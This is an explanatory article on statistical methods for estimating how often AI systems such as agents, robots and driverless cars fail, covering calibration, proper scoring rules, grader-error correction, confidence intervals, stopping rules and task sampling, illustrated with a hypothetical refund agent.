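# Estimating how often an AI system will fail, and what harm follows, from records of its trials

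## What an outcome model is

An outcome model is an estimate of how likely each possible result is when a particular AI system is used in a particular situation. The system may be a warehouse robot, a driverless car or an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task by calling software tools. Engineers build the estimate from records of earlier attempts with known results. They use it to judge how often the system will fail, how much harm the failures will do, and whether to deploy it.

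Most AI tests report an average success rate, which doesn't show when a system is likely to fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. The windingness of the road is enough to predict how a journey will go for one system, and fog is enough for another. Two of the six show no simple pattern. A passenger about to drive into foggy mountains needs an estimate for that trip, which the average does not provide.

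### System, context, trial and outcome

The *system* is everything under assessment: the model, its tools, its settings and its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example of why the boundary should be this wide. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The repair goes wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. With so wide a boundary, however, changing a prompt or tool creates a new system, and evidence about the old one may no longer apply.

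The *context* is everything fixed before an attempt begins, including the task, the user's request and the starting state. It excludes anything the user types during the attempt. A *trial* is one recorded attempt by the system in one context, together with its *outcome*. The outcome may be success or failure, a type of failure, an amount of time, or a cost.

The person, program or model that labels the outcome is usually called the *grader*. Graders make mistakes. For example, the AI company Anthropic describes an agent that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. The agents' stated confidence matched their results better on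 the cleaned set, since an agent looks overconfident when the grader marks its correct answer wrong. An outcome model learned from such records predicts the grader's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

Assessors also choose what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count an agent that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands over to a human as a success. Another assessor could reasonably do the opposite, and the two sets of probabilities would not be comparable.

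With these terms in place, the quantity of interest is

P(outcome | context, system),

the probability of an outcome given the context and the system. An *outcome model* is any estimate of it. A table with two rows can be an outcome model, and so can a large neural network.

### One context or a mix of contexts

A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or declines. A trial fails if the agent pays a refund that the shop's rules forbid or withholds one that they require. 90% of requests are routine and 10% are disputed (for example, the customer says the parcel never came, but the courier's record shows a delivery). The agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 12% of disputed ones. For simplicity, each type of request counts as a single context.

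The 1% and the 12% are *failure probabilities*, each the chance of failure in one given context. The *failure rate* is their average over a stated mix of contexts:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.021, or 2.1%.

In 1,000 requests the shop should expect about 21 failures, 12 of them among the 100 disputed requests. The failure rate depends on both the agent and the mix of requests. If a faulty batch of kettles pushes the disputed share up to 30%, the rate rises from 2.1% to 4.3% without any change in the agent. It therefore matters whether the *test distribution*, the mix of contexts in the trials, resembles the *deployment distribution*, the mix that the system will meet in use. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that running every test case more often does not help if the mix is wrong.

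### Chance and ignorance

An agent given the same disputed request twice can succeed once and fail once. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, setting the temperature (how randomly a language model picks its words) to zero where the models allowed it. Outcomes still varied between runs. The researchers point to causes such as arithmetic rounding and server load. This chance variation in outcomes is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice.

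Not knowing the probability is a separate kind of uncertainty, known as *epistemic* uncertainty. Suppose the shop has run 100 disputed trials and seen 12 failures. Its estimate of 12% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. After 10,000 trials the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, but the next disputed request is exactly as likely to fail as before. Milletarì and Kundu treat the success probability of a fixed task as a generally unknown number that stays the same across repeated attempts, even when the outcomes differ. No outcome model can therefore predict every result. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes an ideal predictor, whose only remaining error comes from chance in the system it predicts.

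The distinction between chance and missing knowledge depends on what the assessor records. A coin toss normally counts as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the distinction is clear only within a chosen model. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring more features can reduce what looked like chance. To someone who knows only that a request has arrived, the refund agent appears to fail at random 2.1% of the time. Recording the type of request explains part of that apparent randomness.

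More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although textbook accounts often add this to its definition. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two definitions can conflict, using a hidden fact that fully determines the answer to a future question. No amount of ordinary data bears on the hidden fact, so the uncertainty never shrinks, but a single observation of another type settles it. Similarly, if the shop's tests never included a gift card, a million more card refunds would not show how the agent handles one, but a few gift-card trials might expose a fault at once. Repeating the same measurement does not remove systematic errors either. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes these as errors that repeat whenever someone takes the measurement in the same way. For example, a grader that overlooks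 a certain mistake will still overlook it in the ten-thousandth trial.

Delseny and colleagues also separate two meanings of probability that safety engineers use. A probability can be a frequency in repeated experiments, which suits disputed refunds because they arrive every day. A failure that nobody has yet seen has no occurrences to count, so its probability has to be a judgement based on assumptions.

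### Judging the probabilities

One bad refund cannot refute a forecast that put its probability at 1%. An assessor has to compare many forecasts with many outcomes, and forecasts can be good in more than one way.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a forecast calibrated if the event happens in 100 × *p* percent of the cases given probability *p*. Real forecasts seldom repeat a value, so analysts usually sort them into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with how often the event happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues criticise this because the result can change with the choice of bins. Their method uses the data to determine the bins, and fits a curve of the event's estimated frequency that never falls as the forecast rises.

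A model that predicts 2.1% for every refund request is calibrated on average, because 2.1% of the requests do fail. But it is nearly useless to staff who want to check the riskiest requests by hand, because it assigns every request the same risk. With the true probabilities, they could check the disputed tenth of the requests and catch 12 of every 21 failures.

The constant forecast lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher failure probabilities to the trials that fail. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random failure was given a higher failure probability than a random success, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The true probabilities for the refund agent score only 0.74, because 9 of every 21 failures happen on routine requests that look just like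 the ones that succeed. So a modest AUROC may reflect chance in the system more than any defect in the outcome model.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Multiply each of them by five and it stays the same, although the probabilities are now badly wrong. A measure sensitive to both properties is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with failure as 1 and success as 0. Lower is better. For a disputed request with forecast *x*, the expected score is

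0.12 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.88 × *x*² = 0.1056 + (*x* − 0.12)².

The 0.1056 comes from chance, and no forecaster can get below it. The other term disappears only when *x* is 0.12. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster can do no better, in expectation, than to report the probability she believes. The rule is *strictly* proper if any other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because on disputed requests an honest forecast of 12% would have an average error of 0.21 and a false forecast of 0% only 0.12. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces these rules to meteorology.

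Here are four outcome models for the refund agent, with the scores each would get over a very long record. The last column gives the *logarithmic score*, another strictly proper rule. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Forecast (routine / disputed) | AUROC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (1% / 12%) | 0.74 | 0.0195 | 0.087 |
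| Constant (2.1% / 2.1%) | 0.50 | 0.0206 | 0.102 |
| Never fails (0% / 0%) | 0.50 | 0.0210 | infinite |
| Five times too high (5% / 60%) | 0.74 | 0.0440 | 0.159 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues split a mean score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the problem itself. For the forecasts in the bottom row, that gives 0.0245 − 0.0011 + 0.0206 = 0.0440. These forecasts rank requests as well as any forecasts can, but miscalibration makes their score much worse.

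The top three Brier scores are close, and by this measure a claim that the agent never fails looks almost reasonable. One reason is that most of each score comes from chance. Another is that the Brier score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 1 at which someone might act on a forecast. A shop whose failure probabilities lie between 1% and 12% has no use for most of those thresholds. The logarithmic score separates the models more clearly, and it gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the agent fails even once. The economist Reinhard Selten thought this penalty unacceptable. There is some case for such a severe penalty when failures are rare, though a single success misgraded as a failure would be enough to trigger it.

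In real data too, forecasts can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Among the solar-flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, one from the Korean space weather agency was well calibrated but discriminated worst, while one from Trinity College Dublin discriminated better but had the poorest calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar difference across 15 language models when they asked agents how confident they were in finished work. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Users of such a model can trust its average confidence more than before, but may still be unable to tell which answers to check.

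### Where the subject comes from

The basic definitions come from reliability engineering. The aviation standard that Delseny and colleagues quote defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its required function without failure, under specified conditions and for a specified period. Targets can be severe, such as the US aviation goal, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. These methods are hard to apply directly to AI. Delseny and colleagues observe that a reliability standard for road vehicles allows for random errors in hardware but treats software errors as purely systematic, meaning that a design change can remove them. Components that learn from data have both random and systematic errors, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that current software standards do not fit them.

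Roboticists approached the problem by asking whether a machine could judge its own competence before it accepted a job. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) bring together their work on "machine self-confidence". This covers the expected outcome of a task, the quality of the robot's planning method, the validity of its model of the world, its fit with what the user wants, and its past experience. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) define competency as a belief about outcomes under given starting conditions, and estimate it with a learned simulator. In one example, an aircraft reports 80% confidence that it will reach its target within ten minutes.

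Machine-learning researchers built nearly the same thing by training one model to predict another's score. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, called such a model an assessor and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write it as R̂(r | π, μ), the estimated probability of score r for system π on task instance μ. This is P(outcome | context, system) in different notation.

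### From trials to a decision

The refund shop's owner wants to know whether to deploy the agent, which can't be read directly from the trial records. An assessor first uses the trials to estimate the probability of failure in each context, then weights these probabilities by the deployment distribution to get an overall failure rate. The assessor then estimates reliability over the period or number of tasks that matters to the shop, because the owner cares about a year of refunds while a customer cares about only one. Failures also differ in *severity*, which is how much harm each does once it has happened. Aviation engineers define risk as the combination of frequency and severity, and the shop's expected harm depends on the same combination. The owner needs all these estimates to choose sensibly between full deployment, routine requests only, and no deployment. An error in an early estimate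 affects every later one. If the failure probability on disputed requests is 24% instead of 12%, the overall failure rate is 3.3% instead of 2.1%, and the estimates of reliability and harm are wrong as well.

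## Estimating a failure rate from recorded trials

The simplest outcome model is a single number, the fraction of recorded trials that failed. If the refund shop's log holds 21 failures in 1,000 requests, the estimate is 2.1%. How much the shop can trust that number depends on how the trials got into the log, who graded them, and how many there are.

### What goes into the record

An assessor first has to choose what counts as one trial. For the refund agent, one trial is one request, from the customer's first message to the payment or refusal. For aircraft flight controls, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests counting per flight instead of per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. Trials of different versions also need separate records. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*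 (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they ran on the same version of the software.

The shop should decide how to count unfinished runs before it sees the results. Suppose 30 of 1,000 runs time out, and 20 of the other 970 fail. Dropping the unfinished runs gives a failure rate of 2.06%, but counting them as failures gives 5%. An agent that leaves a customer without an answer has failed, whereas a crash of the test computer reveals little about the agent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent that failed an automatic check in 121 of 381 test conversations, every time because it had returned no response. Dropping those conversations would have lowered the recorded failure rate from 32% to zero.

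Trials chosen because they failed are even more misleading. Of the shop's 21 failures, 9 were on routine requests and 12 on disputed ones. Rerunning those 21 requests on the unchanged agent should produce about 9 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.12 = 1.5 failures. If an engineer had edited the prompt in the meantime, to no effect, 19 or 20 failures would still disappear, and the engineer might credit the edit. Rerunning the 979 successes would produce 19 or 20 new failures, so the overall rate would not change.

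Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this problem for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools after failing. Their procedure uses the original failure labels only to sort and weight the tasks. It then makes several new runs of both the old and the new agent on every evaluation task, so the failures that led to an edit are not used to evaluate it.

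### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an automatic grader catches 90% of the refund agent's failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of its successes. With a true failure rate *f*, a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *a*, the grader reports failures at the rate

*p* = *s f* + *a* (1 − *f*) = 0.9 × 0.021 + 0.01 × 0.979 = 0.0287.

The shop sees 2.87% instead of 2.1%, and a third of the reported failures never happened. Solving for *f* gives the correction,

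*f* = (*p* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*) = (0.0287 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.021.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in terms of failure rates, as this section does.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader's mistakes can make the measured failure rate too high or too low, depending on how common failures are. For this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate is 9.1%. The measured rate is therefore too high for routine requests (1.9% instead of 1%) and slightly too low for disputed requests (11.7% instead of 12%).

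In practice nobody knows *s* and *a* exactly. People estimate them by checking the grader's verdicts by hand, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. In the notation used here, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *f*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *f*)² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀] / (*s* − *a*)²,

where *n* is the number of automatically graded trials, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of true failures and true successes that people checked. With *n* = 10,000, *m*₁ = 100 and *m*₀ = 1,000, the standard error is 0.40 percentage points, against 0.14 for a perfect grader. Three quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, then, checking more successes by hand helps most.

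Checking by hand takes a lot of work, however. People would have to check about 4,760 random requests to find 100 true failures, and those labels alone would give an estimate of the failure rate with a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, without an automatic grader. The correction saves work mainly when the shop can get known failures with little effort, or can measure the grader once and reuse the result for many versions of the agent.

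Researchers disagree about reusing a grader's error rates on new trials. Lee and colleagues favour this correction over rival methods because it stays unbiased when the checked trials and the test trials contain different proportions of failures. That holds if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, one grader's *s* − *a* was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Because the correction divides by this difference, small errors in *s* and *a* become large errors in the estimate when the difference is small. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The refund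 shop could have a milder version of this problem. If a new agent's wording doubles the grader's false alarms to 2% and the shop still assumes 1%, its corrected failure rate will be 3.2% when the true rate is 2.1%.

Some graders' results cannot be corrected. In one batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automatic check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a catch rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, the formula becomes 0/0, and any true failure rate fits the record. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in another set, but the pass-or-fail verdict never used its notes or quality scores. The developers could make the verdict use them, which would help more than any statistical adjustment.

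### From a count to an interval

With the labels settled, suppose that *n* independent trials each fail with probability *f*. The chance of exactly *k* failures is the binomial probability

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *f*ᵏ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

and the natural estimate of *f* is *k*/*n*. For 12 failures in 100 disputed requests the estimate is 12%. The usual approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 5.6% to 18.4%.

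That approximation is poor for small counts. After zero failures it gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial formula directly. For 12 failures in 100 trials, it runs from 6.4%, the failure rate at which 12 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, to 20.0%, the rate at which 12 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. If the number of trials is fixed beforehand, intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

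A Bayesian assessor starts instead from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before the test. The Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is convenient because it behaves roughly like *a* failures and *b* successes already seen. After *k* failures in *n* trials, it becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with mean (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 12 failures in 100 trials give a mean of 12.7% and a central 95% range of about 7% to 20%. This range nearly matches the Clopper–Pearson range. Given the prior, it has a 95% probability of containing the failure rate, whereas the Clopper–Pearson guarantee is about how often the method's ranges contain the true rate over many uses.

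When a test of *n* trials finds no failures, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate *f* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*. It follows from the chance of *n* successes in a row, which is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is 0.99%, so an agent that fails on 1% of routine requests has about a 1-in-20 chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake. The rule also applies to graders. The check caught none of the food-ordering agent's 23 defects, so the upper bound on its catch rate is 13%.

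After 300 trials without a failure, the choice of prior matters. Beta(1, 1) gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate, while the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common way to express ignorance, gives 0.64%. The two bounds would hardly differ if the record contained many failures.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

These intervals assume that the number of trials did not depend on the results. Suppose a team wants to show that an agent fails less than 2% of the time, and the true rate is exactly 2%. The one-sided 95% upper bound first drops below 2% after 149 trials with no failures, 236 with one, 313 with two, or 386 with three. A team that commits to 149 trials will wrongly pass the agent 4.9% of the time. A team that checks after every trial and stops as soon as the bound drops below 2% has three more chances to pass it by trial 386, which raises the probability of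 a wrong pass to 10.7%. If the team can keep running trials indefinitely, that probability slowly approaches 100%.

The stopping rule affects how often bad agents pass, even when a team uses a Bayesian bound. Some Bayesians conclude that early stopping is harmless because the Beta posterior depends only on the counts, so the stopping rule doesn't change it. But a team that used the Beta(1, 1) posterior to decide when to stop would pass this particular agent almost exactly as often as a team that used the other bound, because the two bounds nearly coincide.

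One remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance. Another is to plan a few looks at the data and divide the 5% error allowance among them, for example 1.25% for each of four looks. A third is to use an *anytime-valid* test, which needs somewhat more evidence but has an error guarantee that holds whenever the team stops. Cai and colleagues cite a recent one designed for deciding whether to accept changes to a self-modifying agent.

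### Many tasks, several attempts at each

Testers of language-model agents often run each task several times. Attempts at the same task share its difficulty, so 500 attempts spread over 100 tasks give less information about the agent's general performance than one attempt at each of 500 tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu work out how much less. Let task *i* have success probability ρᵢ. Over *N* attempts, the observed success rate on that task varies around ρᵢ with variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/*N*. The ρᵢ also differ between tasks, with variance τ². For a task drawn at random these two variances add up, and averaging over *M* independently drawn tasks divides the total by *M*:

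variance of the mean = [τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ) / *N*] / *M*.

The formula is the same for failure rates, since a failure rate is one minus a success rate.

One of their examples is a population with two kinds of task. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on the first kind, which makes up 75% of the population, and with probability 0.8 on the second. The mean success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The between-task variance τ² is 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. The within-task variance is 0.16 for both kinds. With 100 tasks and 5 attempts at each, the standard error is

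√[(0.0675 + 0.16/5) / 100] = 0.032.

Treating the 500 attempts as independent would give a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 500) = 0.021, which is a third too small. The same formula gives the standard error for other ways of allocating the runs.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.032 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.026 |
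| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.021 |

More attempts at the same 100 tasks can never bring the error below 0.026. For this purpose, the tester should use the 500 runs on 500 different tasks, if that many exist. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping of attempts by task and 0.025 when they ignored it.

Repeated attempts still show which tasks the agent solves only sometimes, and they are necessary for estimating pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at one task all succeed. They also suffice if the tester cares only about these 100 tasks, because the between-task term then disappears and the standard error for five attempts per task is 0.018. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to know about tasks outside the benchmark, so the larger standard error is usually the relevant one.

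An assessor can apply this without knowing τ², because the sample variance of the *M* task success rates, divided by *M*, estimates both terms together. If the refund shop builds 1,000 test requests from 50 templates, it should likewise compute one failure rate per template and treat the templates as the tasks.

### Choosing which tasks to run

Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so testers may want to run only some of its tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing those tasks, using published results from ten agent benchmarks. It tests random choice and thirteen methods that use only what a tester knows about the tasks beforehand. For each agent, it measures how far the success rate on the chosen tasks is from the rate on the full benchmark, and how many failures the chosen tasks expose.

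Two methods illustrate the results. *Category Partition* groups tasks by features such as software repository, task type and length, then takes one task from each group in turn, longest first. The other method uses a language model to rate several aspects of each task's difficulty and takes the hardest tasks first. The table gives median results across agents when the budget covered 20% of the tasks, with errors in percentage points.

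| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents | Error: random | Error: Category Partition | Failures found: random | Failures found: hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 | 13 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 27.4 | 53.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs) | 296 | 13 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 607 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 88.6 | 109.0 |
| SWE-bench Mini (software bugs) | 50 | 28 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
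| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 13 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 37.2 | 53.0 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command line) | 89 | 101 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 11.2 | 15.0 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 26 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 38 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 164 | 32 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 17.1 | 23.0 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 240 | 22 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 30.3 | 44.0 |

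Choosing hard tasks exposes more failures on every benchmark but gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, with a median error of 25.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. A tester who knew each task's chance of being picked could correct the estimate by weighting the results, but a ranking by difficulty doesn't provide those chances. Hard tasks also cost more to run. The same number of tasks cost $80 with this method and $47 with Category Partition, compared with about $225 for the full benchmark.

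Category Partition beat random choice on seven of the ten benchmarks and had the lowest error of any method on five. Using 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it estimated the score of one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, to within 0.8 points. It is still a risky default. On USACO, its error was more than three times that of random choice. On SWE-bench Verified, using 50% of the tasks instead of 20% increased its median error from 1.8 to 2.8 points, while the error of random choice fell to 1.6. The method takes tasks from each group in turn, and the study did not weight the groups by size, so small groups have too much influence. Thirty of the 89 groups in SWE-bench Verified contain a single task.

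Random choice also lets a tester predict the error. For 100 tasks drawn from 500 at a failure rate of 27%, the binomial formula, adjusted for drawing from a finite set, gives an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Asgari and colleagues observed 3.3. Category Partition has no comparable formula, so a tester using it on a new agent would learn the size of the error only by running the whole benchmark.

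### The limits of counting

For very rare failures, even a perfect grader and a perfectly random sample leave the assessor needing an enormous number of trials. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the reasoning behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

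ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles on their own.

That is the best case, in which no one dies. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the assessors would need to observe about 96 deaths, and the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. Only rare events require this much driving. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles would be enough to test an injury rate.

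Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993. They considered a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no prior opinion about its reliability. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving an even chance to another billion, a figure taken from requirements for civil aircraft.

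Finding and fixing faults during the test does not avoid this problem. In one military-style command and control system, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often are fixed first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. A bad fix can also introduce a new fault, so the system needs another long run without failures after each repair.

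The main reply is that assessors seldom start from ignorance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, combine road tests with evidence from before the tests, such as formal checks of a simple backup system that can stop the car. They ask the assessor for only one prior judgement, the probability θ that the car already meets some ambitious target ε. They then choose the least favourable prior consistent with it. For a test with no deaths, this puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. Reaching 95% confidence then takes approximately

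*n* = ln[19 (1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε) miles.

If *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, the formula gives 69 million miles with θ = 0.9, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ = 0.1, it gives 476 million miles, about 1.7 times their figure.

Nearly all of the saving comes from the prior. An assessor with θ = 0.9 believed before the first mile, at odds of 9 to 1, that the car was at least as safe as a human driver. The 69 million miles raise those odds to 19 to 1, so the argument depends on where the 90% came from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up, suggests estimating it from the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini had already considered such evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no earlier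 opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 90% requires eight successes in eight comparable projects. They knew of no good way to measure whether two software projects are comparable. They accepted that test results and a good development record together justify more confidence than either alone, but did not expect a dramatic improvement.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They wrote that cheaper computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, which moved the doubt from the number of trials to the simulator and the program that grades the trials.

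## Predicting failure from the features of a task

The refund shop can't use a single failure rate to decide which requests to check by hand. It also can't count failures separately for each request, because most customers' messages have never been sent before. Instead, it can use its records to fit a second model that predicts the probability of failure from a description of a request. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call such a model an *assessor*. Here, the tester is the person who builds and uses an assessor.

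### Fitting an assessor

Each trial supplies a context and an outcome. The tester turns the context into numbers called *features*, which must be available before the attempt begins. This rules out the length of the whole conversation, even though it might predict failure well, since angry customers write more. Some features are plain facts, such as whether the request is disputed. Others come from an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) compared OpenAI's embeddings with simpler methods such as word counts. The embeddings gave the better predictions more often, and the first 1,024 of their 3,072 numbers were enough.

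A common assessor is a *logistic regression*. For the refund agent, let *x* be 1 for a disputed request and 0 for a routine one, and let *p* be the failure probability. The model is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*,

where *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of failure. Whatever the right-hand side comes to, *p* stays between 0 and 1.

Training consists of choosing the weights *w*₀ and *w*₁ that make the *training loss* as small as possible. The usual loss is the logarithmic score, added up over the records. With 12 failures among 100 disputed requests, those records contribute

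−12 ln *p* − 88 ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.12. The 900 routine requests, with 9 failures, give *p* = 0.01 in the same way. So *w*₀ = ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, and *w*₁ = ln(0.12/0.88) + 4.60 = 2.60. A dispute multiplies the odds of failure by e^2.60, or about 13.5.

With one yes-or-no feature, an assessor only reproduces a table of two failure rates. It becomes useful when there are many features and most combinations of them appear in few records or none. Logistic regression estimates failure rates for these combinations by assuming that each feature shifts the log-odds of failure by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, does not make this assumption, but it usually needs more data.

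The right loss function is less obvious when the outcome is an amount, such as money wrongly paid out. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* tested different choices on twenty prediction problems with tabular data. In the problems with numerical answers, assessors had to predict the size of another model's error. Some trained directly on the measure of interest, such as squared error. Others trained on a substitute measure, and the researchers converted their predictions back to the original one. A substitute that levels off for large errors did best, perhaps because the largest errors were mostly due to chance and this substitute kept them from dominating the training.

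Applying that result to harm is risky because the largest errors matter most there. Suppose 90% of the agent's mistakes cost $1 and 10% cost $100, and no feature separates them. The average cost is $10.90. If an assessor levelled off the costs with the study's formula, learned their average, and converted it back to dollars, its estimate would be about $2.90.

### Testing and recalibrating it

With 1,024 features and 1,000 records, a logistic regression can usually match every recorded outcome, including those due to chance, and still be useless for predicting the outcome of the next request. Testers therefore hold some records out of training. In one of their experiments, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo trained assessors on 21,016 questions, used another 5,254 to choose among them, and reported results on a further 11,259. If the refund shop writes several test requests from one template,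 it should either train on all of them or hold them all out. Otherwise the assessor can do well on the held-out requests by recognising the template.

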